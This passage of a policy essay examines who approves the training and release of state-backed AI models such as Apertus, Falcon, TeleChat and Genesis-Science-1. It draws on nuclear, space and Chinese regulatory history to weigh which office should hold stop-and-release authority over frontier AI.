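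ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS released an updated version, Apertus 1.5, on 24 July 2026. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use and modify the model, including commercially. Neither the announcement from CSCS (2026) nor the steering committee's published duties identify who approved the release.

### Falcon and TeleChat

Officials were more closely involved with the Falcon models, which come from the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), part of Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council. The council announced in May 2023 that anyone could use Falcon 40B, a 40-billion-parameter model, for research or business, according to Reuters' *Abu Dhabi makes its Falcon 40B AI model open source* (2023). Faisal Al Bannai, an adviser to the UAE's president, spoke for the later launch of an Arabic version, according to Inc. Arabia's *Abu Dhabi’s TII Launches Arabic Version Of Its Falcon LLM*.

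But the body that announced Falcon did not necessarily approve it. It is unclear whether the council, TII's managers or the research team decided to release the model, or who authorised its training. The money presumably came from the emirate.

TII's largest model, Falcon 180B, dates from September 2023. Its recent models are much smaller, such as the one with 7 billion parameters that TII announced in *Big leap for UAE's homegrown AI* (2026). The models' licences vary. According to the *Falcon2-11B Technical Report* (2024), the Falcon 2 licence adds an acceptable use policy to terms based on Apache 2.0.

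Abu Dhabi owned the Technology Innovation Institute, but the institute trained Falcon models on computers owned by Amazon, through its cloud service. Amazon could have halted a training run, and the US government could have ordered Amazon, as an American company, to do so.

China Telecom, which the Chinese central government controls, has avoided that dependence. It released the first TeleChat models in 2024, with 7 billion and 12 billion parameters, along with code and part of the training data (He, Wang and colleagues, *TeleChat Technical Report*, 2024). From its newest series, Xing 4, the company has published the weights of a 29-billion-parameter version, which it trained entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. It has also pretrained a 285-billion-parameter version on 8,192 Ascend chips and is training a trillion-parameter model, according to *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026). Huawei's engineers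 helped with an earlier generation, according to the *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025).

*TeleChat to Xing4* is an engineering report, with sections on the models' design, training software and computers. It has no section on who in the company or the government approved the training runs, who paid (presumably China Telecom), or how the models compare with the best available. The choice of chips may be the clearest effect of state ownership, since the report stresses the company's sustained investment in Chinese hardware, but US export controls gave every Chinese developer a reason to make the same choice.

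### A public mission with a private developer

The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission began with an executive order in November 2025 and aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, leads it, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026). Despite comparisons with the Manhattan Project, Genesis is a collection of projects rather than one big model. Its first-year cohort had 297 projects by October 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

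The mission's first open-weight model, Genesis-Science-1, was still under development in August, FedScoop reported. A private company, Arcee AI, is doing most of the work. It is responsible for obtaining the computers and for training, evaluating and releasing the model, according to its *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research*. The executive order, in a passage Lockwood quotes, had offered federal supercomputers and secure cloud systems for training large models. Genesis has public money, including over $320 million in awards announced in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science*, but it is unclear how much of it, if any, pays for this model.

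The department has the most control over data. Its scientists supply material from the national laboratories, and nothing enters the programme until it passes the department's release review. The scientists also design tests and validate the results. If officials disliked how the model was developing, they could withhold data or decline to endorse the model, but Arcee would still have the computers and presumably the weights.

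The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* says that "people will approve decisions involving safety, security, publication, and resource use", but does not name those people. The passage describes how the finished system will work, so it may refer to a scientist checking an experiment rather than an official approving the model's release.

| | Apertus | Falcon | TeleChat and Xing 4 | Genesis-Science-1 |
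|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Two public universities | Abu Dhabi's government, through TII | China Telecom, a state-owned company | Unclear; Arcee develops it with the Energy Department |
| Funder | CSCS and the ETH Domain | Presumably Abu Dhabi | Presumably China Telecom | Arcee secures the computers; the full cost is not public |
| Who approved training | The steering committee controls resources; no separate approval is on record | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
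| Who approved release | Unclear | Unclear, though the government's council announced it | Unclear | Arcee conducts the release; final approval is unclear |
| Release terms | Apache 2.0 | Open weights, under various licences | Open weights for some models | Open weights planned |
| Largest model | 70 billion parameters | 180 billion | More than a trillion, in the previous generation | Not announced |

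### China's permission system

The Chinese government can keep a developer's products off the market without owning the developer. Since August 2023, any company offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion has had to carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Before approving a registration, officials query the model themselves, and the company cannot legally launch the service until it passes. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

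The tests mainly cover what a model says, so a model could pass them and still be very good at hacking. Under technical requirements published in 2024, a developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a separate list of questions it should not answer. The risks covered include subversion of state power, discrimination and breach of copyright.

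Officials have used the system to delay products. Baidu unveiled its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until 31 August, when the regulator cleared a first group of models. In July 2024, the Financial Times reported that a Hangzhou company had failed its first review without a clear explanation, asked its peers what to change, and needed months to pass. The same newspaper reported in June 2025 that the regulator was holding up AI features Apple and Alibaba had developed for iPhones in China, apparently because of the trade war with the United States. If so, officials were using a safety review for leverage in the trade dispute. There is no publicly known case of officials blocking a Chinese model because it might cause a catastrophe.

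The state also holds shares in some of the companies. In 2021, a firm backed by state bodies, including a fund that the internet regulator had helped to set up, bought 1 per cent of a ByteDance subsidiary that held licences for its Chinese news and video apps. The stake came with one of three board seats. Like the American golden share in US Steel, it gives the state far more influence than the sum invested would suggest. But the stake covers only part of ByteDance, and there is no public sign that the state-appointed director has ruled on an AI model. City governments have made more ordinary investments. Funds from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in the model developer Zhipu in 2025, and are not known to have gained a say over its releases.

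The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* calls this approach "state steering". It argues that Beijing has little reason to seize laboratories because it can already influence them through registration, procurement and the allocation of computers. A takeover might also drive away engineers, as jhallard warned about American laboratories. The essay predicts formal nationalisation only if a company becomes indispensable and resists guidance, or in a crisis such as a war over Taiwan. This forecast fits what Chinese officials have done so far.

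### Owning and permitting in one country

China's rules for generative AI make no exception for state-owned developers. The first models cleared, in August 2023, included ones from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Shanghai AI Laboratory, both state institutions, alongside those of private companies. A state-owned developer faces the same regulator as a private one when it launches a model publicly, so state ownership adds little to an official's power to prevent a launch.

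Ownership matters more before the launch. The rules exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public, so registration does not cover training or internal use, and a regulator can only reject what a private company submits. China Telecom's owner can control both training and internal use, because the Communist Party chooses the company's top executives, who can start or cancel a training run or decide which chips to buy.

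The difference is smaller in practice than on paper, because the Chinese government can also put informal pressure on private companies. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged the private developer DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei chips. The attempt failed for technical reasons, unintentionally delaying the model.

Registration is also a weak control over publishing weights, the step whose consequences are hardest to reverse. The rules apply to services, and it is doubtful whether a developer that only posts weights for others to download is providing one. US release clearance appears to have the same gap. A state that owned the developer could decide not to publish the weights, but the public owners described here have mostly published them.

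### How much this says about a frontier project

Releasing these models was an easy decision. Apertus scored 69.6 per cent on MMLU, a common test of knowledge, while OpenAI's GPT-5 scored above 92 per cent, according to Sanders and Schneier. They consider Apertus closer to the model behind the original ChatGPT of 2022. In the slides for *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI* (2026), Schlag compares it with Meta's Llama 3, from 2024. Schlag also told CSCS that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models". Anyone looking for help with a cyberattack already had better tools, so the Swiss universities added very little risk by publishing Apertus. None of the four projects is publicly known to have paused a training run because its model looked dangerous.

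The Swiss researchers' independence is weak evidence about how a frontier project would work, because Apertus was much smaller. It used about a fifteenth of the computing that would bring a model under the FRONTIER Act, and about a hundredth of the computing in the $1 billion run imagined earlier for a state project. Sanders and Schneier estimate that Apertus's computing would have cost between $36 million and $100 million at commercial rates. A parliament may let professors run a project of that size, but it would probably want a say in a billion-dollar run, as would the armed forces.

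The public projects' dependence on private companies is more likely to carry over. China Telecom's new models use an attention design from DeepSeek, and the Swiss team used an Alibaba model to score Apertus's answers during training. Singapore's public project, SEA-LION, at first trained models from scratch but later mostly adapted ones from Google and Alibaba. In the United States, Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) reported that another private company would provide models to the national laboratories. A government that shut down private development to make its own project safer might also cut off much of the technology its project relied on.

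China's registration system may be the more useful precedent, because it covers services built on some of the country's most capable models. It shows that officials can hold back a commercially important product for months without owning its developer. But they were mostly checking for forbidden speech, which they could do by asking a model a few thousand questions, and it takes much longer to find out whether a model can escape its developer's control.

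## Who decided in state-run nuclear and space programmes

State-run AI projects have not yet faced a hard decision about a dangerous model. The US government has faced many hard decisions about nuclear weapons and spacecraft, and enough of the documents are now public to show who could have refused.

### The Trinity test and the atmosphere

The US Army took charge of building an atomic bomb in 1942, through the secret Manhattan Project. The government had been slow to start. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes how Lyman Briggs, who ran the first American uranium committee, filed away a British report on how to make a bomb instead of showing it to his scientists. Once the government committed to the project, it spent more than a hundred times as much in three years as it had in the previous three.

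In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller noticed that a nuclear explosion might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. If fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton recalled thinking it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to run that risk. Another physicist, Hans Bethe, found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation and said in 1982 that he "didn’t believe it from the first minute", according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. After further calculations, Teller agreed that the reaction could not spread.

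Teller and two colleagues set out the argument in a secret report in August 1946, a year after the Trinity test of 16 July 1945. The report may not match the wartime calculation exactly. The three compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy that hot electrons would radiate away, and deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever the data were uncertain. The losses were larger at every temperature. The margin was narrowest at a little over 100 billion degrees, where the air would still lose 1.6 times as much energy as it gained. To ignite the air, a bomb would also have to heat a ball of it about 57 metres in radius to that temperature. The Trinity device was about 100 million times too weak to do this, according to a 2026 forum post, *Nuclear Physics of Alex Zhao's Comment for Pacing the Frontier*.

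The post was a reply to Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher who had used the story to warn that countries in an AI arms race would take terrible risks. The post's main point is correct, that the scientists did not think they might well destroy the world when they went ahead. By the morning of the test they were joking about it, and Enrico Fermi reportedly offered bets on whether the bomb would destroy only New Mexico.

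Ord criticises the procedure because wartime secrecy prevented anyone outside the project from checking the calculation, and those inside it wanted the bomb to work. He suggests that a second team should have worked independently on the problem while a "red team" looked for the best arguments against going ahead. Compton could have said no, and reportedly claimed later that he would have if the odds of disaster had been worse than about three in a million. The forum post casts doubt on that story. If it is true, one official chose the acceptable risk for everyone on Earth. There is no known record of anyone putting the question to the president.

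Hitler may have heard a similar worry. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, wrote that the physicist Werner Heisenberg would not say for certain that a fission reaction could be kept under control, and that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" that the Earth might become a glowing star. Germany failed to build a bomb mostly for other reasons.

### How the scientists lost the decision on use

Many scientists on the American atomic bomb project had joined because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. Germany gave up on a large bomb programme in 1942 and surrendered in May 1945, but the American project continued. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) reproduces an April 1945 memo in which General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, told President Truman that the target "was always expected to be Japan". Nobody had made the German threat a condition of continuing,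 so nobody was forced to reconsider when that threat ended.

The scientists had no formal say over how the government would use the bomb. In 1941, President Roosevelt gave nuclear policy to a small group of senior officials, and his science adviser Vannevar Bush told the scientists not to discuss it. In May 1945, Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, set up the Interim Committee, a group of civilians, to advise on the bomb. The members took the danger seriously. At an early meeting, Stimson said the bomb could become "a Frankenstein which would eat us up", according to the Nuclear Museum. On 31 May, the committee agreed that the best target would be a war plant surrounded by workers' houses.

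A group of project scientists in Chicago objected to using the bomb in a surprise attack. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) proposed demonstrating it on a desert or a barren island in front of representatives of other countries. The scientists argued that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for an agreement to ban such weapons. If no agreement was possible, they thought the United States should delay showing that the bomb worked, to lengthen its lead. They expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome America's head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the report.

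They also wanted the country's political leaders to weigh the decision, which "should not be left to military tacticians alone". A military censor softened that passage and inked out another sentence. In one sense they got what they asked for, because civilians considered the question, but the civilians decided against them.

Stimson's Interim Committee (1945) had a Science Panel (1945) made up of Oppenheimer, Compton, Fermi and Ernest Lawrence. On 16 June, the four recommended telling Russia, France and China about the bomb before using it, but saw no demonstration likely to end the war. The committee agreed with them on 21 June and confirmed that the bomb should be used without warning, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Ralph Bard, the Navy's representative on the committee, dissented six days later and asked for a preliminary warning to Japan, but this did not change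 the decision. On 19 July, the committee was again preparing questions for the Panel, this time about future research.

In July, the physicist Leo Szilard collected about 70 signatures from project scientists on a petition to Truman. It asked him to publish detailed surrender terms and give Japan a chance to accept them, and to consider the arms race that using the bomb might start. Truman never saw it. According to Ord, its main effect was to encourage Groves to act against Szilard and fire many of those who had signed.

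Money may have played a part too. Szilard recalled that James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, told him Congress would want to know what it had got for the $2 billion spent on the bomb. Szilard opposed using the bomb, so his account needs some caution. But the Franck group had expected the same argument and had tried to answer it by pointing out that the country had large stocks of poison gas, which the public opposed using.

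Unlike the scientists, Stimson succeeded. OSTI, the Energy Department's information office, recounts that he removed Kyoto, Japan's old capital, from the target list. Groves resented this and was still calling it "interference" in an interview from about 1963, which Wellerstein published in *The Most Awful Responsibility*. Stimson had no better evidence than the scientists, but he ran the department that would carry out the attack, and the president backed him.

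Groves also told the interviewer that Truman had never signed a formal order to drop the bomb. The Army's order of 25 July let its air force drop the first bomb after about 3 August and further bombs as soon as they were ready. Wellerstein doubts that Truman realised there would be two bombs in quick succession. On 10 August, the day after the Nagasaki attack, Groves reported in a memo that another bomb would be ready within about a week. General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, wrote on the memo that nobody was to use it on Japan "without express authority from the President". Truman told his cabinet that afternoon that he had stopped the atomic bombing because the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible.

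Until Marshall wrote that note, the military could continue bombing unless the president intervened. One sentence in the note required it to get his permission before each attack, so Truman's personal reluctance was enough to prevent a third bombing.

### A civilian commission under the president

The scientists had more success once they could argue in public. In October 1945, the War Department backed a bill that would have let serving officers run the country's nuclear programme. Scientists from the project lobbied Congress and the press against it, and Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill for civilian control. Truman signed a heavily amended version of McMahon's bill as the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude from this period that technical experts may play a critical role but need political skill.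 In October 1946, after the Act had passed, 109 academics met at Harvard and unanimously opposed a military monopoly of atomic energy, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Scientists Concur On Civil Control Of Atomic Power* (1946).

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created an Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians, whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent. The commission owned all the country's fissile material and nearly all the plants that could make it, so no private company could start a rival project. It could approve research and reactors, and it hired contractors to run its laboratories.

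The commission had much less power over weapons. It could develop or make them only with the president's express consent, which he had to renew at least once a year. The work would have had to stop without that renewal, but no president withheld it. The president could also order the commission to give bombs to the armed forces. The military's liaison committee could take objections through the Secretary of War or the Navy to the president, who made the final decision.

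The commission first made a real attempt to refuse a project in 1949, after the first Soviet test. Its scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, and three of the five commissioners agreed. Truman ordered the work to continue in January 1950. The United States tested a hydrogen device in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb that used fusion in 1953. The short gap makes it doubtful that American restraint alone would have prevented the weapon. The commissioners' objection had little effect because, on weapons, the law had made them the president's advisers and contractors.

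Truman used his authority to restrain the military. In 1948, he refused its request to take custody of the bombs, and he kept to that decision until 1951, when he transferred nine bombs to the Air Force during the Korean War. His civilian commission had been much more effective at protecting the president's control of the weapons than its own.

The commission also had a conflict of interest, because from 1954 it both promoted private nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress abolished it in 1974 and moved safety regulation to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission. That history supports Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal for an outside Board over a state AI project.

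### Nuclear tests and Castle Bravo

The commission and the military usually jointly proposed each series of nuclear tests, and the president approved it. A task force at the site then decided when to fire each device. Presidents could also call off a test. In July 1946, the second explosion at Bikini Atoll left the target ships badly contaminated, and Truman cancelled the third. Groves had also wanted to save the bomb, since the country had very few.

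Truman was less firm in 1952, when the first hydrogen device was due to explode three days before a presidential election. Vannevar Bush and others wanted to leave the decision to the next president. Truman let officials know that he would welcome a technical reason for delay, but he did not order a delay. The weather was good, and the test went ahead on 1 November.

On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a more practical hydrogen bomb in a test called Castle Bravo. Its designers expected an explosion equal to about 5 million tons of TNT, but the actual explosion was three times as large. They had assumed that lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel, would contribute nothing to the explosion. According to Ord, it contributed more energy than the other form.

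At a briefing around midnight, forecasters told the task force that the winds were becoming less favourable. Its commanders could have postponed the test but kept to the schedule. Fallout reached more than 230 Marshall Islanders and 28 American servicemen on nearby atolls. It also reached the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat outside the announced danger zone, and the boat's radio operator died that September.

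The test series resumed within four weeks. The task force greatly enlarged the danger zone and set stricter wind limits for testing. Officials in Washington considered a moratorium that spring but decided against it. The United States did not pause testing until late 1958, when the Soviet Union and Britain also paused.

President Eisenhower's authority had been little protection in March, because he relied on the same mistaken estimate as everyone else. Moving a decision to a higher office can correct for an agency's impatience but not for an error that nobody has noticed.

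Ord uses Bravo to question the confidence of the scientists who had ruled out igniting the atmosphere. Ord argues that they should have been at least 99 per cent sure of having made no major mistake, yet their successors made one on a calculation they had studied for longer. A threefold error could have wiped out the 1.6-fold margin in the 1946 report, but it would not have made the Trinity bomb 100 million times more powerful. Ord's argument is stronger when applied to the possibility that the scientists had missed a reaction, since the Bravo designers had overlooked one. Teller and his colleagues could not exclude this, and ended by admitting a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some other way and calling for more work.

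### The night before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. NASA, a civilian agency, owned the shuttle, but a private company, Morton Thiokol, made its booster rockets. Rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the joints of each booster.

The evening before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers learned how cold the morning would be and held a telephone conference with NASA managers. The coldest seals on any previous flight were at 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12°C), and they had let gas past. The engineers recommended waiting until it was at least that warm. One NASA manager, George Hardy, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Another, Lawrence Mulloy, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April.

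Thiokol's managers asked for a few minutes to talk privately. During the break, a senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then approved the launch without the engineers' support. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay. The NASA officials who made the final decision never heard about the dispute.

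Thiokol therefore effectively had a veto, which it used and then withdrew within a few hours. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the company's managers had changed their minds at NASA's urging, "to accommodate a major customer". Contractors normally had to show that a shuttle was ready to fly, but the managers reversed the burden of proof that night, and the engineers felt they had to prove that it was not ready.

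NASA was under pressure to fly more often. It flew nine missions in 1985 and aimed for 24 a year by 1990, partly to serve paying customers. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later argued that schedule pressure was only part of the explanation. NASA and Thiokol had seen damaged seals on earlier flights and had gradually come to accept them. The engineers' data were also limited, and seals had been damaged on one warm flight too. Both explanations are plausible, and neither depends on the shuttle being privately owned.

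The agency grounded the shuttles for 32 months, redesigned the joints and set up a safety office that reported to the head of NASA. In 2003, NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and investigators found that many of the same organisational failings had returned.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Challenger commission, asked people at NASA how likely a shuttle was to fail catastrophically. Working engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100 per flight and managers at about 1 in 100,000. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or roughly 1 in 68.

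### When a launch needs the president

Challenger's next mission was due to carry Ulysses, a space probe with about 11 kilograms of plutonium fuel. Under a 1977 directive, nearly every American launch of a nuclear system needed White House approval, although the president's science adviser could usually give it. The adviser approved the Cassini mission to Saturn in 1997, despite protests about the 33 kilograms of plutonium on board. There is no public record of a president refusing such a launch.

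President Trump replaced that process in August 2019 with a memorandum, *Launch of Spacecraft Containing Space Nuclear Systems* (NSPM-20). It divides the government's own launches into three tiers. The rem in the table is a unit of radiation dose, and an average American receives about 25 rem in 40 years.

| Tier | Which launches | Who authorises them |
|---|---|---|
| I | Those with radioactive material up to 100,000 times a standard international transport limit | The head of the agency sponsoring the mission |
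| II | Those with more material, a reactor using low-enriched uranium, or at least a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of exposing someone to 5 to 25 rem | The same agency head, after a review by other agencies |
| III | Those with a reactor using any other nuclear fuel, or at least a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of exposing someone to more than 25 rem | The president, after the same review; for civilian missions, the science adviser may decide |

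Under separate guidelines, the chance of exposing anyone to more than 25 rem should not exceed 1 in 100,000. A launch with an estimated risk between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100,000 therefore meets the guideline but still needs the president's approval. The guideline is advisory, so it does not forbid a launch with a higher risk.

Missions with a higher estimated risk need approval from more senior officials, up to the president, but the memorandum's main effect was to let less senior officials make more of the decisions. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) noted that lower-risk missions would no longer need White House approval. Designers would also know in advance what level of risk was acceptable, unlike AI developers under the unpublished framework of August 2026.

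A review board drawn from up to seven agencies checks the quality of the safety analysis, but it does not do its own analysis and cannot veto a launch. The sponsoring agency can limit who takes part in the review when national security requires it. The sponsor is also responsible for the analysis that determines the launch's tier, which affects whether the agency or the president must approve it. If NASA's managers had been as optimistic about a nuclear launch as they were about the shuttle, they could have underestimated the risk by a factor of a thousand, and a launch that needed the president's approval might have stayed with the agency.

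The president's role covers only the government's own launches. The Secretary of Transportation licenses commercial launches in all three risk tiers. Decisions about the riskiest launches therefore go to a higher office when the launch is the government's than when it is commercial.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Ord recommends treating the history of the bomb as the story of "another traveller's journey in a nearby land" rather than as a map. People's behaviour is the part of that history most likely to recur, because a state AI project would also have budgets, schedules and secrets, whereas the technology is much less similar.

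Officials could control bombs because they were scarce physical objects. After Nagasaki, the United States expected to finish a new plutonium bomb about every ten days, so General George Marshall could stop the next one with a note. The Atomic Energy Commission controlled the nuclear industry by owning its raw material. A model's weights, by contrast, can be in several places at once. Stealing them is also more dangerous than stealing bomb secrets, because the thief would need only computers to use them. Soviet spies obtained about 10,000 pages on the bomb, by one Soviet estimate, but the Soviet Union still had to build an industry before it could test one in 1949.

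The atomic bomb also had only one customer, so no company lost sales when Truman held back the third bomb. A frontier model, by contrast, can earn billions of dollars a year. The space shuttle is a closer comparison in this respect, because NASA had promised regular flights to paying customers. If a state AI project sold access to its models, its managers would probably feel the same pressure to keep to a schedule.

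NSPM-20 depends on a unit of harm, the rem, that experts accept even though they may disagree about the chance of a 25-rem dose. AI has no equivalent, since neither the computing used in training nor test results show how likely a disaster is. People estimating AI risks would therefore have even more room for optimism than NASA's managers had.

The most important difference may be when the danger begins. A bomb or a rocket does relatively little harm before someone fires it, so officials can usually prevent the harm by refusing in the last hour. A model can do harm before its release, as OpenAI's models did in July, so a president who decided only on release might decide too late. The start of a training run is a closer parallel to Trinity than release is, because officials would have to rely on calculations about a model that did not yet exist.

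## Which office should hold the authority

Control over frontier AI would depend on who held the power, as control over nuclear weapons did. President Truman stopped the atomic bombing of Japan in one afternoon. Four years later, three of the five atomic energy commissioners opposed a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb but could not prevent it. For frontier AI, Congress could give the power to the president, a department, an independent commission or the courts, or keep some of it for itself. It could also leave decisions to each developer's board and give a public body a veto.

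These offices differ in how fast they can act, how much they know about AI, how well they keep secrets and who can hold them to account. They also differ in how much damage somebody could do by capturing them through appointments, money or pressure.

### The president and the departments

Alexander Hamilton made the classic case for a single decision-maker in 1788. He wrote that one executive could act with "secrecy" and "dispatch", while putting several people in charge "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". Chief Justice John Roberts relied on those passages in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), a Supreme Court decision about which officials the president may fire.

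The president's advantages in speed and accountability are smaller for AI than they sound. A president can order a halt within minutes, but only after somebody has explained the danger, and no president has time to study the safety case for every training run. Voters can blame the president only for decisions they know about, and the administration kept its August framework for reviewing models secret. A second-term president also cannot stand for re-election.

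Outsiders can also lobby a president directly. An early draft of the June executive order gave officials 90 days to review a model. According to media reports cited in the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), the venture capitalist David Sacks, who had left his post as White House AI czar in March, persuaded Trump to hold the order back. Sacks dropped his objection when the review period was shortened to 30 days. The Brennan Center adds that some developers had made large donations to Trump or his projects while lobbying for exemptions.

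A department would bring more staff and a more regular procedure, but each of the likely ones has a weakness:

- Commerce has CAISI's testers, and it acted against Fable 5 three days after the model's release. It also exists to promote American business.
- Homeland Security has a badly weakened cybersecurity agency. By June 2026, the administration had cut that agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center.
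- Energy has supercomputers and long experience of dangerous secrets, but it is helping to build Genesis-Science-1 and would be judging that model's competitors.
- Defense includes the NSA, which knows a great deal about hacking. The department is also a large customer with grudges of its own. A federal judge concluded that it had abused executive power, unconstitutionally, when it labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk.

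The Commerce Department looks like the best of these for now, because testers are harder to replace than lawyers or investigators. But the president can fire any secretary, so giving a power to a department mostly means giving it to the president indirectly.

The extra step is still useful, because the president has to overrule an official who refuses, and the public may notice. In October 1973, President Nixon ordered Attorney General Elliot Richardson to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson refused and resigned, and his deputy also refused. The next official in line fired the prosecutor, but the public reaction was so strong that Nixon had to accept a new one.

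### Courts, Congress and the developer's own board

The president cannot fire federal judges, which makes courts the best protected of the candidates, but they are badly placed to decide whether a model is dangerous. *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), an essay about nuclear power, questions whether generalist judges would handle complex safety trade-offs better than an untrained president, and adds that judges usually act only after an agency has decided. Judges are much better at deciding whether Commerce had any power over a hosted model, or whether officials treated two companies alike.

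Courts can decide matters that must be kept secret. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has considered surveillance requests in secret since the 1970s. It normally hears only the government's side, so a similar court for AI would need to let the developer's lawyers reply.

Congress controls federal spending and can question officials under oath. As the Brennan Center points out, it is also the only branch that can create and fund an independent body to license models. But its 535 members could not have debated Astra in the two days before its release. Congress can write the rules and check how officials apply them, but it cannot make decisions about individual models.

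A developer's board has the most information and can act first. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) compares two companies' proposals for adding a public check. OpenAI's June blueprint would require CAISI to evaluate a frontier model before release, but CAISI could not block the model, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed letting the government block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests.

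Only Anthropic's proposal gives the public a veto. Under OpenAI's, the government's influence would depend on how many testers CAISI could hire, since the company could wait out an overworked agency. Khan also warns that CAISI would develop its methods with the companies it measures. An agency that keeps revising its standards is open to influence from whoever has the most technical knowledge, usually a developer. Khan thinks that because there are only about five frontier laboratories to assess, the government might do the work faster and more independently than private assessors would.

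| Office | Speed | Expertise | Secrecy | Accountability | Damage if captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| President | Minutes, once briefed | Depends on advisers | Strong | To voters, for decisions they know about | Very high, because the president also commands the armed forces |
| Department | Days | Good where it has testers | Strong | To the president, and to Congress through hearings | High |
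| Commission | Days to weeks | Potentially good | Fairly strong | Divided among the members | Moderate if the members are independent, high if not |
| Congress | Months | Weak | Fairly strong in small committees | To voters | Low for one model, because a majority has to agree |
| Courts | Days to months, and only if somebody sues | Strong on law, weak on AI | Strong | Appeals and written reasons | Moderate |
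| Developer's board with a public veto | Minutes to days | Best | Strong, including against the public | To shareholders or trustees | High for that company's models |

No office is best in every respect. The offices that act slowly are the hardest to capture, and those that know the most about AI have the most to gain from a model's release. A law can use several offices if it gives each one the kind of decision it handles well.

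### One person to stop, several to start

If an official stops a safe model by mistake, the developer loses time and money but can start it again, whereas releasing a dangerous model may cause harm that can't be undone. One person should therefore be able to stop a model, but starting, resuming or releasing one should require the consent of several people. Hastings-Woodhouse similarly suggests that the proposed Board for a state project make reversible decisions, such as changing a reporting rule, by simple majority and potentially irreversible ones by supermajority.

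Suppose five officials review each model before release. Each approves a dangerous model 20 per cent of the time and refuses a safe one 10 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If all five must consent, a dangerous model gets through with probability 0.2^5, or 0.03 per cent. A safe model gets through with probability 0.9^5, or 59 per cent, so the officials block 41 per cent of safe models.

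| Approvals needed for release | Dangerous models released | Safe models held back |
|---|---|---|
| One official decides alone | 20% | 10% |
| Three of five | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| Four of five | 0.7% | 8.1% |
| All five | 0.03% | 41% |

Five officials make fewer wrongful releases and fewer wrongful delays than one official if the rule requires three or four approvals. Beyond three, each extra approval required prevents some wrongful releases but causes more wrongful delays. If ten of 100 models are dangerous, requiring four approvals rather than three would prevent about half a dangerous release, on average, and delay about 6.6 more safe models. That is worthwhile if a dangerous release is at least 13 times as bad as a delay, which seems easily true of a model that could cause a catastrophe. Requiring five approvals rather than four is worthwhile only if a dangerous release is at least about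 460 times as bad.

The same figures show why a stop ordered by one person should be short. If any one of the five could halt a model, it could run only when all five agreed, and they would halt 41 per cent of safe models. On the $1 billion training run imagined earlier, idle computers cost $10 million a day. If one objector could keep them idle for 45 days, the expected loss on a safe model would be about $184 million. If one objector could instead halt the run for a day, after which four of the five could restart it, the expected loss would fall to about $40 million, assuming everyone voted as before. A dangerous model would restart only 0.7 per cent of the time.

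All this assumes that the officials err independently, which they often would not, since they might all read the same flawed test report. Suppose such a report fools all five about one dangerous model in ten, and each official still errs 20 per cent of the time overall. Requiring four approvals would then let through 10.1 per cent of dangerous models instead of 0.7 per cent, and requiring a fifth would barely help. The mistaken estimate before the Castle Bravo test was a shared error of this kind. In such cases, a second team running its own tests would help more than extra voters.

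The votes are also not independent if one person can fire anybody who votes the wrong way.

### Whether a commission can still be independent of the president

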